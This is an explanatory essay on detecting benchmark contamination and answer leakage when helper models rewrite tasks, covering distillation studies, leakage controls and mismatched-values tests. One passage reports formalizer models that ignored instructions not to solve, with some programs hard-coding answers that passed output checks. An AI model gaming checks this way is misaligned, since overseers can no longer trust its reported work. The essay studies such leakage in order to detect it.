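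CoDeC, a 2025 method, tests whether a model is familiar with a whole dataset. As *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it, the tester measures how confidently the model predicts an item's text, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The added item should help a model that doesn't know the dataset by showing it the style and format. It should help much less if the model has already memorised that style and format.

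Methods that look for unusually predictable text have become less reliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models trained on test questions together with long worked reasoning. Training raised the models' log-probabilities about as much on similar unseen questions as on the test questions, which left little difference to detect. The researchers think the models learned how to solve such questions rather than memorising the text. If so, a helper trained this way could leak answers to new items as easily as to old ones.

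**Proof-verified rewriting.** When a model alters test items automatically, the new reference answers are often wrong, and those errors can look like contamination. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every item will score 80 percent and appear to have lost 20 points compared with the original items. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three earlier methods gave correct reference answers for only 80 to 87 percent of the items they produced from MATH, a set of competition-style problems.

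RePro tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. A model changes the numbers, structure or story of a problem without solving it, and the system discards versions that are unclear or impossible.
2. A second model translates the new problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A judging model compares the translation with the problem three times and must approve it each time.
3. A theorem-proving model looks for a proof of the answer, and Lean checks it.
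4. The system keeps the item only if the proved answer is the quantity that the problem asks for.

Every item that RePro kept was clear, solvable and correctly answered by the researchers' criteria, partly because the system filters on those criteria. But people who checked a sample of 2,400 items from all four methods agreed with the automatic results. The translation is the least reliable step, because a model checks whether it matches the original, and Lean can only prove what the translation states. The procedure produced a usable version of 88 percent of the GSM8K problems but only 59 percent of the MATH problems, and it failed more often on harder ones.

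Many models did worse on the new versions. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level of MATH. But some models improved, which Zhou, Li and colleagues often attribute to clearer conditions and more standard notation. A gain from clearer wording can therefore offset the drop that occurs when a model can no longer rely on memorized questions. If each is 10 points, the score will not change, and the audit will miss the contamination.

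### Solutions in the text of a task

Contamination audits assume that the answer is in the training data, but it can also be in the task. The earlier examples from SWE-bench included bug reports that suggested the fix. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) looked for such cases in two smaller versions of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, and recalculated the results of an agent running on GPT-4. Converting its percentages into tasks gives these figures:

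| | Lite (300 tasks) | Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as solved | 54 (18.0%) | 112 (22.4%) |
| Solution in the report or its discussion | 18 | 37 |
| Fix wrong or incomplete | 8 | 25 |
| Left after excluding both | 28 (9.3%) | 50 (10.0%) |

The totals add up only if the agent solved all of the 18 and 37 tasks. These tasks therefore make up a third of its successes, and solutions may also have leaked for tasks it failed. Some of the leaked solutions appeared in the discussion below a bug report, which matters only if the agent could read that discussion.

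Later accounts disagree about whether the problem has been fixed. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) says that Verified addressed it by having developers vet all 500 tasks by hand, but the 37 leaked solutions suggest that the problem remains. A developer checking whether a bug report is clear enough may even consider a suggested fix a strength.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that some benchmark bugs are older than the models' training data, so the models may have seen the fixes. SWE-bench-Live continually adds recent bugs to make recall less likely, but a new bug report can still contain the solution. Testers therefore have to check separately for recall and for solutions in the report.

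### Comparing the lift on old and fresh items

Exam researchers often compare candidates' results on new and repeated questions. A tester can do the same with a helper by measuring its lift on old public items and on fresh items of equal difficulty, written after its training ended:

difference = lift on old items − lift on fresh items.

Suppose the solver gets 50 percent of each set right in the original wording. With the rewrites, it gets 70 percent of the old items and 55 percent of the fresh ones, gains of 20 and 5 points. If the sets are alike in every other way, the 15-point difference comes from the helper's familiarity with the old items. A developer should expect the helper to add 5 points on new tasks.

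A reliable comparison takes many items. With 400 items in each set, the solver might gain 96 old items and lose 16, a net gain of 20 percentage points, and gain 36 fresh items and lose 16, a net gain of 5 points. The difference between these net gains is 15 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 21. With 100 items per set and the same proportions, the interval is about 3 to 27.

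The remaining 5 points are not necessarily a comprehension gain, because the helper may have solved some of the fresh items. This is also why a difference of zero doesn't clear a helper:

| Invented helper | Lift on old items | Lift on fresh items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls answers to old items | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Works out every answer it leaks | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only clarifies | 20 | 20 | 0 |

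A helper that multiplies 0.8 by 1.2 for the shop item can also multiply 0.6 by 1.4 for the gym item from the coaching example. It will write 0.84 into the second rewrite, and the solver will gain about as much as before. To distinguish the last two helpers in the table, the tester needs another method, such as removing the derived results from the rewrites and running the solver again.

A helper that only clarifies can also produce a positive difference if the old items are badly worded and the fresh ones are clear, because it has more to improve in the old set. The fresh items should therefore match the old ones in reading difficulty as well as in the skill they test.

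The solver's own memory can hide recall by the helper. In the example, the solver could work out 50 percent of the old items. Suppose it also remembers some answers, which raises its score to 60 percent in the original wording but leaves it at 70 percent with the rewrites. The lift on the old items is then 10 points instead of 20, and the difference between the old and new lifts falls from 15 points to 5. The tester also can't use this solver to check that the two sets are equally difficult, because its memory makes the old items look easier than they are. People who haven't seen the items, or a model trained before the old set came out, would give a fairer comparison.

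Altered items can show recall more directly, because the tester can read the mistake in the rewrite. If the tester raises the second change to 50 percent, a helper that does the multiplication will write that the changes multiply the price by 1.2. If it writes 0.96, it has probably recalled the old item, though it may have misread the new one. Old answers recurring across many altered items would be much stronger evidence of recall.

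### Search text that repeats the evidence

Some helpers write for a search engine instead of a solver. In query expansion, a model writes a passage that might answer a question, and the system adds it to the search query. The passage may contain mistakes, but it should share enough words or meaning with real documents to help the search engine find them. Yoon and colleagues asked whether these passages only repeat information from the model's training data.

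They tested two methods with seven models on three fact-checking benchmarks, where a system must find evidence for or against a claim. Query2doc adds the model's passage to five copies of the claim and searches by matching words. HyDE turns the claim and the passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and searches with the average. A claim counted as matched if the reference evidence implied at least one sentence of the passage, not counting sentences that copied the claim. Between 27.6 and 83.5 percent of the claims were matched, depending on the benchmark, model and method.

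The results below are for Query2doc with GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. The score is the average percentage of the reference evidence that appeared in the first five search results.

| Claims | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.0 | 36.4 |
| Matched (75.8%) | Not reported | 40.5 |
| Unmatched (24.2%) | Not reported | 23.8 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that, on average, expansion helped only when the passage contained such a sentence. But they compare the 23.8 for unmatched claims with the 31.0 for all claims. Unmatched claims may be about obscure facts, which are hard to find with any query. To know whether the passages helped, we need the score for the same unmatched claims without the passages.

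The published averages are compatible with very different effects:

| Assumption | Matched claims, without → with | Unmatched claims, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups start at the same score | 31.0 → 40.5 | 31.0 → 23.8 |
| No effect on unmatched claims | 33.3 → 40.5 | 23.8 → 23.8 |
| Equal gain in both groups | 35.1 → 40.5 | 18.4 → 23.8 |

Each row averages about 31.0 overall without the passages and 36.4 with them. In the last row, the passages add 5.4 points whether or not they repeat the evidence. The main finding therefore remains unproven, but running a plain search on each group would be enough to test it.

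A matching sentence also shows only that the model knew a fact, not that it had memorised the benchmark. One passage repeated the years of military rule in Nigeria given in the evidence, but a model could have learned those years from many other texts. Another passage, about the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, included a fact about lung cancer that the reference evidence didn't contain. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced any passage to particular training data, and suggest experiments with invented or new facts. Testing claims about events after the model's training would also show how much query expansion helps when the model can't already know the evidence.

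## Reasoning written by a teacher that has seen the answer

In one common way of training reasoning models, developers deliberately show the model the answer. Researchers can therefore compare what the model writes with and without the answer, whereas a contamination audit has to infer whether the model has seen it.

In chain-of-thought distillation, a teacher model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) on many problems, a filter keeps the chains that end in the correct answer, and the developer trains a student model to produce similar text. The student may be a smaller model or a copy of the teacher.

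If the teacher fails a problem every time, the filter leaves nothing to train on for that problem. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) addresses this by giving the teacher the correct answer as a hint and prompting it for reasoning that leads there. Several later methods do the same. The resulting reasoning ends in the right answer and passes the filter, so developers have tended to assume that it is as good for training as reasoning written without the hint.

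### Changing only whether the teacher saw the answer

Lee and colleagues tested this assumption in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They gave mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also included the correct answer and asked the model to reason its way to it. They call the second method answer-conditioning.

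The model made two attempts per problem with each prompt, and the researchers kept the first correct one. They used only the 935 problems that it had solved both ways. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on the blind chains and one on the answer-conditioned chains, and tested both on new problems with no answers in view. These are their average scores over three training runs:

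| Test | Trained on blind chains (%) | Trained on answer-conditioned chains (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before any training, the model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500. Training on the blind chains left that score about the same, while training on the answer-conditioned chains made it much worse, even though every chain in both sets was correct. The answer-conditioned chains caused no loss on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels and a loss of about 20 points on the two hardest.

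The answer-conditioned chains were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another copy on the shortened chains. That copy scored 95.0 percent, so length was not the cause.

The students also did worse when the answer-conditioned chains came from a different model. With teachers from two other model families, Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points on MATH-500. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution instead of an answer, the loss on the main test was 9.5 points. Two multiple-choice tests showed no clear loss, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the little derivation needed to choose an option. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the hard science questions in one of those tests, GPQA-Diamond, take several steps to answer.

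A developer who follows STaR shows the teacher the answer only for the problems it failed. When Lee and colleagues imitated this, 45.8 percent of the training chains were answer-conditioned, and the student scored 91.2 percent on MATH-500 instead of 95.2, a loss of 4.0 points. If the loss were proportional to the share of such chains, it would have been 0.458 × 16.2, or 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the failed problems also taught the student something new, which offset part of the loss.

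### How early the answer appears

To find out what was wrong with the chains, Lee and colleagues looked at where each one first states the answer. They call a chain answer-first if this happens in the first fifth of the reasoning. The answer-first rate of a set of chains is

answer-first rate = number of chains with position < 0.2 / number of chains,

where the position is the share of the reasoning that comes before the first mention of the correct answer.

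Here are two invented chains for the price item, each 30 words long:

| Chain | Words before the first "50" | Position |
|---|---|---|
| It should be 50. Cutting 50 by 20 percent gives 40. Raising 40 by 20 percent gives 48, which matches the final price. So the original price was indeed 50. | 3 | 0.10 |
| The cut leaves 0.8 of the price. The rise multiplies that by 1.2. Together they leave 0.96 of the price. Dividing 48 by 0.96 gives 50, the shop's original price. | 25 | 0.83 |

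One of the two chains is answer-first, so the rate is 50 percent. A correctness filter would keep both, but the answer-first chain only checks a number the writer already had. A student that learns to write this way will have no such number to check on a new problem.

Of the answer-conditioned chains, 47.4 percent were answer-first, compared with 26.6 percent of the blind ones. The students showed the same pattern on test problems. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains stated its own final answer early in 48.7 percent of its chains, compared with 36.5 percent for the student trained on blind chains. The first student also wrote more and often failed to finish. It gave no usable answer on 7.4 percent of the problems, against 0.4 percent for the other student.

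An early answer is weak evidence about any single text, because more than a quarter of the blind chains also had one. The model may have guessed early and then checked its guess, or the answer may be a small number that also appears in the problem. If a tester mixed equal numbers of chains written with and without access to the answer, then randomly drew one of those with an early answer, the chance that its writer had seen the answer would be 47.4 / (47.4 + 26.6), or 64 percent.

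The rate is more useful for comparing large sets of chains on the same problems. Lee and colleagues measured how much the rate rose when each of eight models could see the answer. The rise correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy each model later lost by training on the chains it had written with the answer in view. With only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99.

They also checked whether the early answers caused the damage. They split the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that were answer-first and 497 that weren't, and trained a student on each group. For comparison, they trained two more students on blind chains for the same problems. In the first set of training runs, the student trained on answer-first chains scored 29.8 points lower than its blind-chain counterpart, and the student trained on the other chains scored 8.6 points lower than its own.

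Then they edited each of the 438 chains by deleting the line that first stated the answer. This removed about 1.4 percent of a typical chain, and a student trained on the edited chains regained 24.6 of the 29.8 points. As with the edits to rewrites, a placebo would make this result more convincing, such as deleting an equally long line from elsewhere in the same chains.

### Seeing the answer and writing toward it

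The answer-conditioned prompt contained both the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that would reach it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction.

| Instruction to the teacher | Student's score on MATH-500 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason toward the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
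| Neutral instruction called "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction called "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the damage therefore came from writing toward the answer rather than from seeing it. The two smallest losses may be slightly understated, because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a memory-saving technique. A blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 percent in its one run, and measured against that score, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points.

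A neutral instruction may not be enough to keep a helper that has seen the answer harmless, though, if its training rewards leaking.

### Reading the reasoning instead of training on it

These students learn from the teacher's text and then take the test without it, while a solver has the rewrite in front of it. A solver can therefore copy an answer that appears early in the text, even though training on that text would harm a student. This means the harm to a student doesn't measure how much a text would give away to a reader. For example, answer-conditioned training did no clear harm on multiple-choice tests, but a helper that names the right option can raise a solver's score on them as much as on any other test.

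*Reasoning that Travels* comes closer to the solver's situation, because its weaker models only read the reasoning of stronger ones. Three stronger models wrote reasoning for AIME competition problems, multiple-choice questions and logic grids, and four weaker models tried to solve the same tasks given part of that reasoning. The researchers divided each chain of reasoning into ten parts of similar length, usually at the ends of sentences. They showed the weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The leakage point is the shortest of these openings that contains the correct answer.

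At each length, the readers had to answer at once in one test and could continue the reasoning first in another. The researchers looked at when each reader first got a problem right, counting only problems that the writer had solved.

On AIME, when readers had to answer at once, 94.5 percent of their first successes came at or after the leakage point, where the reasoning reveals the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1 percent came before it. The unfinished reasoning seems to have given them enough to complete the solution themselves.

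The 88.1 percent figure probably overstates how much the readers were helped. They could solve between 16 and 46 percent of the AIME problems on their own, and each new opening gave them another chance. Some early successes may therefore reflect repeated attempts, as when testers pick the best of several rewrites after scoring. Comparing accuracy just before the leakage point with accuracy without any of the writer's reasoning would avoid this problem.

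The researchers examined 494 openings that led to a first success on AIME problems the reader couldn't solve alone, to see what kind of help came before the answer. None contained the answer. A labelling model classified 47.6 percent as offering an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and 47.4 percent as containing concrete progress, such as a partial calculation. The rest were mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42.

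An opening that offers only an approach resembles the subgoals without values, while one with a partial calculation resembles the 0.96 rewrite.

The logic grids also show how much a partial answer can help. Readers that had to answer at once first succeeded after seeing an average of 82.8 percent of the correct entries, while those that could continue reasoning needed only 37.7 percent.

### A teacher that scores instead of writing

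In a newer method, on-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes nothing at all. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review its use in mathematics and count more than two hundred works in the wider field. The method has four steps:

1. The student attempts a problem on its own.
2. A teacher, which in the original version is a frozen copy of the same model, gets the problem along with privileged information. This is something the student won't have when it is in use, such as the answer or a worked solution.
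3. The teacher reads the student's attempt and computes, at each token, how likely it considers every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

A common measure of the gap between them at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

gap = sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) × log₂ (p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Suppose the student has written "the two changes" and gives "cancel" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4. The teacher has seen that the price was 50 and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.4), or 0.79 bits, and training makes "multiply" more likely.

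An AI that rewrites tasks poses a risk similar to that of a teacher that writes out reasoning after seeing the answer. Robert and Qader explain that a teacher that knows the solution has no reason to hesitate, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to skip the searching it needs when it works alone. They argue that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it by itself. They rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind and plans and hints as safer, though they say the evidence only partly supports this order.

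### What the answer contributes

If the student learns something from the privileged information, a teacher with the right solution should be more useful than one with a solution to a different problem. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, made this comparison with five models. Before training, the models averaged 49.6 percent on four sets of competition problems. After training, they averaged:

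| What the teacher saw | Student attempts of up to 256 tokens (%) | Student attempts of up to 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| A solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Only the correct answer | 45.9 | 44.6 |

Showing the teacher an unrelated solution worked better than showing it only the correct answer, although both left the models worse than before. When the attempts were longer, the unrelated solution even matched the full solution. In a further test on two of the models, wrong answers did about as well as right ones. Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9 percent after training with correct answers and 42.2 and 40.8 percent with two sets of wrong ones. The bare answer seems to have affected training mainly by changing how the teacher behaved, since the information in it made so little difference.

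He, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, arguing that such teachers only control how much the student thinks. They reversed the training so that students moved away from the teacher. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B's score rose from about 27 to 73.8 percent, and the model's responses became almost four times as long. When the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems, the model still reached 71.5 percent.

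But He and colleagues kept the models' built-in thinking mode off throughout. Li, Xue and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3 models of the same three sizes, which averaged 53.5 percent with this mode on and 15.8 percent with it off. Moving away from the teacher may therefore have mostly restored long reasoning that the models could already do. This fits the claim that the gains didn't come from new knowledge. It doesn't show that a solution can never teach a student anything, because a student that moves away from a teacher isn't being trained to learn from it.

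The best evidence that the content matters comes from *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points even from a teacher with no privileged information. The teacher had thinking mode on while the student answered directly, so the student could learn from that difference alone. Giving the teacher a polished solution raised the gain to 3.1 points, but the extra 1.3 points were no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of information.

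They then replaced the polished solution with text of the same length about another problem, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. Replacing a list of key steps in the same way had a similar effect. Each comparison rests on a single training run, but together they suggest that a relevant solution adds a little to what the training achieves without it.

The studies also disagree about how well it works to show the teacher only the final answer. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this worked as well as showing it a full solution, to within 0.2 points, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In Li, Xue and colleagues' experiments, it worked at least 4 points worse. Tian and colleagues also paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly, so much of their students' improvement may not have depended on what the teacher saw. They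 reported each student's best score during training, which can hide a later decline.

The teacher passes no text to the student in this method, so we can't use its results to determine which rewrite would help a solver most. In the experiments of Li, Xue and colleagues, showing the teacher only the answer helped least, even though a solver would benefit most from seeing it. Tests of rewriting can still use the same experimental design. A tester who gives a helper extra information should also try irrelevant information of the same length, because a longer prompt may change how the helper writes.

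### An answer-shown helper as a positive control

A helper that has been shown the reference answer can serve as a positive control for a leakage detector, just as a sample known to contain a disease does for a medical test. The tester runs the same helper twice on the same items, once without the answer and once with it. If the detector can't distinguish the two sets of rewrites, then its finding no leakage in another helper is weak evidence that there is none.

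None of these studies ran such a control on rewrites, but their results suggest how to set one up. Putting the answer in the helper's prompt may not be enough, because Lee and colleagues found that a teacher's text did much less harm when the instruction was neutral. The tester should also tell the helper to write so that the solver reaches the answer.

A second version, in which the helper sees the answer but must not reveal it, would show whether the detector also finds subtle leaks. Tian and colleagues had models write hints from worked solutions under a similar rule. A text search found no answers in the hints. A model-assisted audit of 1,200 problems found an equivalent of the answer in 1.4 percent of the strategy hints written by a large model and 4.2 percent of those written by Qwen3-8B. For hints that named only the type of problem, the figure was at most 0.2 percent. The audit looked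 for equivalents of the final answer, so a hint containing an intermediate result like 0.96 could have passed.

The choice of items matters too. A blind helper that can solve an item may leak its answer, and then both sets of rewrites contain leaks. The tester can avoid this by using items that the helper got wrong in, say, eight separate attempts. Suppose a detector flags 60 percent of the answer-shown rewrites of such items and 10 percent of the blind ones. It then flags 25 percent of the rewrites from a helper under investigation. If that helper's leaks are as easy to detect as those in the control, the share of its rewrites that leak is about

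(25 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.30, or 30 percent.

If its leaks are subtler, the true share is higher.

The tester can also swap in a wrong answer before the helper writes, as Li, Xue and colleagues did with their teacher. If the tester wrongly tells the helper that the original price was 64 and the solver then answers 64, the number must have come from the rewrite. A capable helper may notice the error and ignore it, so this works best on items the helper can't solve.

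### Cutting the rewrite before the first disclosure

The position of the first disclosure can also help in testing rewrites, where the disclosure is the first result that the original task doesn't state. This may come well before the final answer. In long advice, the position can be measured as a fraction of the text, as in the answer-first rate. A typical rewrite is only a few sentences long, so the fraction means little, and it is more useful to test what the solver can do with only the text before the disclosure.

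Suppose a rewrite of the price item starts with an explanation that the second change applies to the reduced price, then gives 0.96 as the combined multiplier for the two changes, and ends with the answer. The tester removes everything from the sentence with 0.96 onward and adds the original item so that the solver still has the whole task. The tester then compares this version with the full rewrite, also with the original item added.

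Over many items, the results might look like this:

| What the solver reads | Lift comes mostly before the disclosure (%) | Lift comes mostly after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original item | 50 | 50 |
| Original item and cut rewrite | 66 | 52 |
| Original item and full rewrite | 70 | 70 |

In the middle column, 16 of the 20 points remain after the cut, so the helper didn't need to disclose any results to produce most of its lift. In the last column, only 2 points remain. The cut may also have removed useful clarifications, so the tester should cut some rewrites that disclose nothing at a similar point and see how much lift they lose.

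Masking or replacing only the disclosed results keeps more of the text, but later sentences may still refer to them. For example, "divide the final price by this factor" reveals a step even after the tester has deleted the factor. Cutting off everything after the disclosed result avoids this.

The tester can also make the solver answer immediately after reading the cut rewrite. On AIME, the readers in *Reasoning that Travels* rarely succeeded this way before the answer had appeared. If a solver does much better than that with cut rewrites of similar problems, the tester has probably overlooked a disclosure. The check is less useful for questions that the solver can answer from what it already knows. On the multiple-choice questions, 64.4 percent of the readers' first successes came before the answer appeared, even though they had to answer immediately.

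## Keeping from the helper what it needs to solve the task

Besides showing the helper the reference answer, a tester can hide any information that the helper needs to solve the task but not to restate it. The rewrite then can't contain any result that depends on that information.

### Solving in private and passing the solution on

A helper can solve a task without leaking the solution. It might work out in its reasoning that the shop's original price was 50 but give the solver only the list of quantities. The solver then gets no more help than it would from a helper that never did the calculation. The tester should therefore judge leakage by how much of the result reaches the solver, not by signs of solving in the helper's reasoning.

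*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) checked both stages in formal translators. The helper is a reasoning model that writes a program, and the solver is ordinary software that runs it. The program is supposed to state the problem and leave the search for an answer to the software.

Three models wrote 2,000 programs for scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. Most prompts told them to leave the solving to the program. A judging model then labelled each paragraph of their reasoning as "solving" if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. The judging model agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

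The models solved anyway. Amonkar and colleagues found solving in 85 percent of the reasoning traces, and in 77 percent it went as far as a complete answer. But the programs seldom used those answers. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9 percent) took something from the reasoning that they should have computed. Applied loosely to the price item, the labels look like this:

| Program for the price item | Label | Programs in the study |
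|---|---|---|
| Prints 50 | Hard-coded | 47 |
| Divides 48 by 0.96 | Partly fixed | 88 |
| Tries possible prices, starting with 50, until one leads to 48 | Steered | 28 |
| Works out the effect of both changes, then divides | Independent | 1,628 |

Checking the output doesn't show whether a program computed its answer or printed a hard-coded one. The reasoning had reached the right answer for 26 of the hard-coded programs, which all passed, and a wrong answer for another 19, which all failed. A developer who looked only at the passes would think that the software had found those 26 answers.

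Independent programs could recover from a mistake in the reasoning. Of the 84 that followed a wrong answer, 32 percent were correct, but 37 of them printed the same wrong answer. Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some subtle copying, but a model that misreads a problem is also likely to build the misreading into its program. If a helper and a solver make the same mistake, that alone doesn't show that one copied the other.

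The 9 percent is not a general rate of leakage either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs, all of them in Python and all for one task, planning a day of meetings in different places. A Python program has to include its own search through the possible orders of visits. When the models wrote for Z3, a tool that does the searching itself, they spent about half as much of their reasoning on solving this task.

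### Hiding the values

Amonkar and colleagues tried two warnings telling the helper not to solve the task, each with an example of what to avoid. The share of the reasoning spent on solving fell from 20 percent to between 14 and 15 percent.

The warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS's hard-coded meeting plans, which fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. But its partly fixed plans rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. The programs behind these plans didn't print a finished plan, but they still followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in its reasoning.

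Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time, place and duration in the two scheduling tasks with a placeholder such as Person1 or T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. In this format, the price item would read "A shop cuts a price by P1 percent, then raises the new price by P2 percent, to F." The helper can still describe how the quantities are related, but it can't write 0.96 or 50.

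With placeholders, the two models tested spent 97 percent fewer tokens on solving, down from 2,820 per problem to 78. The warnings had cut solving by 32 and 18 percent on the same problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.9. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS's meeting plans in Python, from 66 to 82 percent. For 13 of the 28 problems it newly got right, its earlier program had taken the answer from the reasoning.

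With this method, Qwen3.8-27B reasoned 54 percent longer per problem, apparently because it had to prepare for values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at midnight. GPT-OSS reasoned 31 percent less.

A tester could also examine a question rewriter by replacing the values in each question with placeholders. Suppose a solver scores 50 percent on the original items, 70 percent with ordinary rewrites and 66 percent with rewrites that the helper wrote without seeing the values. Then 16 of the 20 points didn't require the helper to know the values. The other 4 may come partly from leaked results, but values can also help the helper understand the question. For example, a helper that sees an interest rate written as 0.05 can guess that it means 5 percent, but it can't do so from a placeholder.

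### The tests of facilitated communication

In the early 1990s, psychologists faced a similar question about human helpers. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often a person with autism, while that person types. Some people seemed to produce fluent messages this way. The facilitator might have been helping them overcome a physical difficulty or writing the messages for them.

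In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested this by asking clients to name or describe pictures. In one condition, the facilitator didn't know what the picture showed. In another, the client and the facilitator each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures the facilitators had seen, which showed that the facilitators had been choosing the words without realising it.

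Other experiments gave the same result. *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by critics of the method, describes one in which 11 facilitators and 11 clients worked in familiar surroundings on tasks such as naming objects and reading. The pairs typed the correct answer when the facilitator knew it, but gave only three correct or partly correct answers when the facilitator didn't know it or couldn't see the keyboard.

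In one experiment, described in an abstract on the research site Behaviorist Book Club, the facilitators of 10 people with autism knew the answers in half of the trials. No participant gave a correct answer that didn't depend on the facilitator's knowledge. In another experiment described on the site, 23 participants each saw a picture while the facilitator was absent. None could then label it accurately, even in their usual setting and with a facilitator of their choice.

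Showing the client and the facilitator different pictures provides stronger evidence than showing the facilitator no picture. If the client types nothing sensible when the facilitator hasn't seen the picture, a defender of the method can blame nerves or the facilitator's lost confidence. Neither would explain why a client looking at a key types "cup" when the facilitator is looking at a cup.

A dissenting 2023 analysis, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, found traces of both the client's and the facilitator's style in typed texts and concluded that the client was not linguistically passive. But it looked at style, and it acknowledges that its methods can't show who supplied the content. The same caution applies to solvers, since a model may explain in its own words an answer that it took from the rewrite.

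### Giving the helper and the solver different values

Hiding the values from a helper resembles the condition with an uninformed facilitator. The equivalent of the different pictures is a mismatched-values test, in which the helper sees one set of values and the solver another:

1. The tester prepares two versions of an item that differ only in their values and have different answers.
2. The helper reads the first version and writes a rewrite.
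3. A program replaces the values that the first version stated with those of the second, and leaves every other number in the rewrite unchanged.
4. The solver answers from the edited rewrite, and the tester compares its answer with the correct answers to both versions.

Suppose the helper sees the usual price item. In the solver's version, the shop cuts the price by 60 percent, then raises the new price by 60 percent, to 192. The changes multiply the price by 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the original price was 192 divided by 0.64, or 300.

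| The helper's rewrite with the solver's values filled in | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| First change: down 60 percent. Second change: up 60 percent, counted on the reduced price. Final price: 192. Wanted: first price. | 300 |
| The two changes multiply the price by 0.96. The final price is 192. What was the first price? | 200 |
| The price was 50. What was the first price? | 50 |
| Take 60 percent off 1, add 60 percent of what is left, and divide 192 by the result. | 300 |

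The correct answer to the solver's version is 300. If the solver answers 50, that answer must have come from the helper, and if it answers 200, it used the helper's 0.96. If it still believes that the two changes cancel, it will answer 192, so an ordinary mistake doesn't look like a leak.

This test can catch a leak even if the tester doesn't find it in the text. If the helper writes "half of a hundred" instead of 50, a search for the number would miss it, but the solver would still give the wrong answer. The test would also expose the ReQueR rewrite that replaced the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 with a series from 102 to 198. If the solver's limits were 250 and 400, the correct sum would be 16,275, but the rewrite would still lead to 4,950.

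Over many items, two helpers might produce results like these (in percent):

| Solver's answer | Original wording | With a helper that clarifies | With a helper that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the solver's values | 50 | 68 | 35 |
| Right for the helper's values | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Anything else | 50 | 31 | 20 |

The second helper could look excellent in an ordinary test, where its answers fit the solver's items, but in this test it lowers the score. Partial leaks end up in the last row, so the tester should also work out which answers would follow from each intermediate result, as with the 200 above.

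The placeholder experiment closely resembles this test, but it hid the values from the helper instead of giving it different ones. The earlier experiments that swapped in wrong values are also related, but in those the tester has to decide which result to change.

If the helper writes "a fifth" for 20 percent, the program will fail to replace it, and a faithful rewrite will look like a leak. The tester can avoid this by telling the helper to copy the stated values as digits. The solver should also get the rewrite without its own version of the item. If it can see both, it may notice the conflict and ignore the rewrite, as the models that Somov and colleagues tested often did with altered values.

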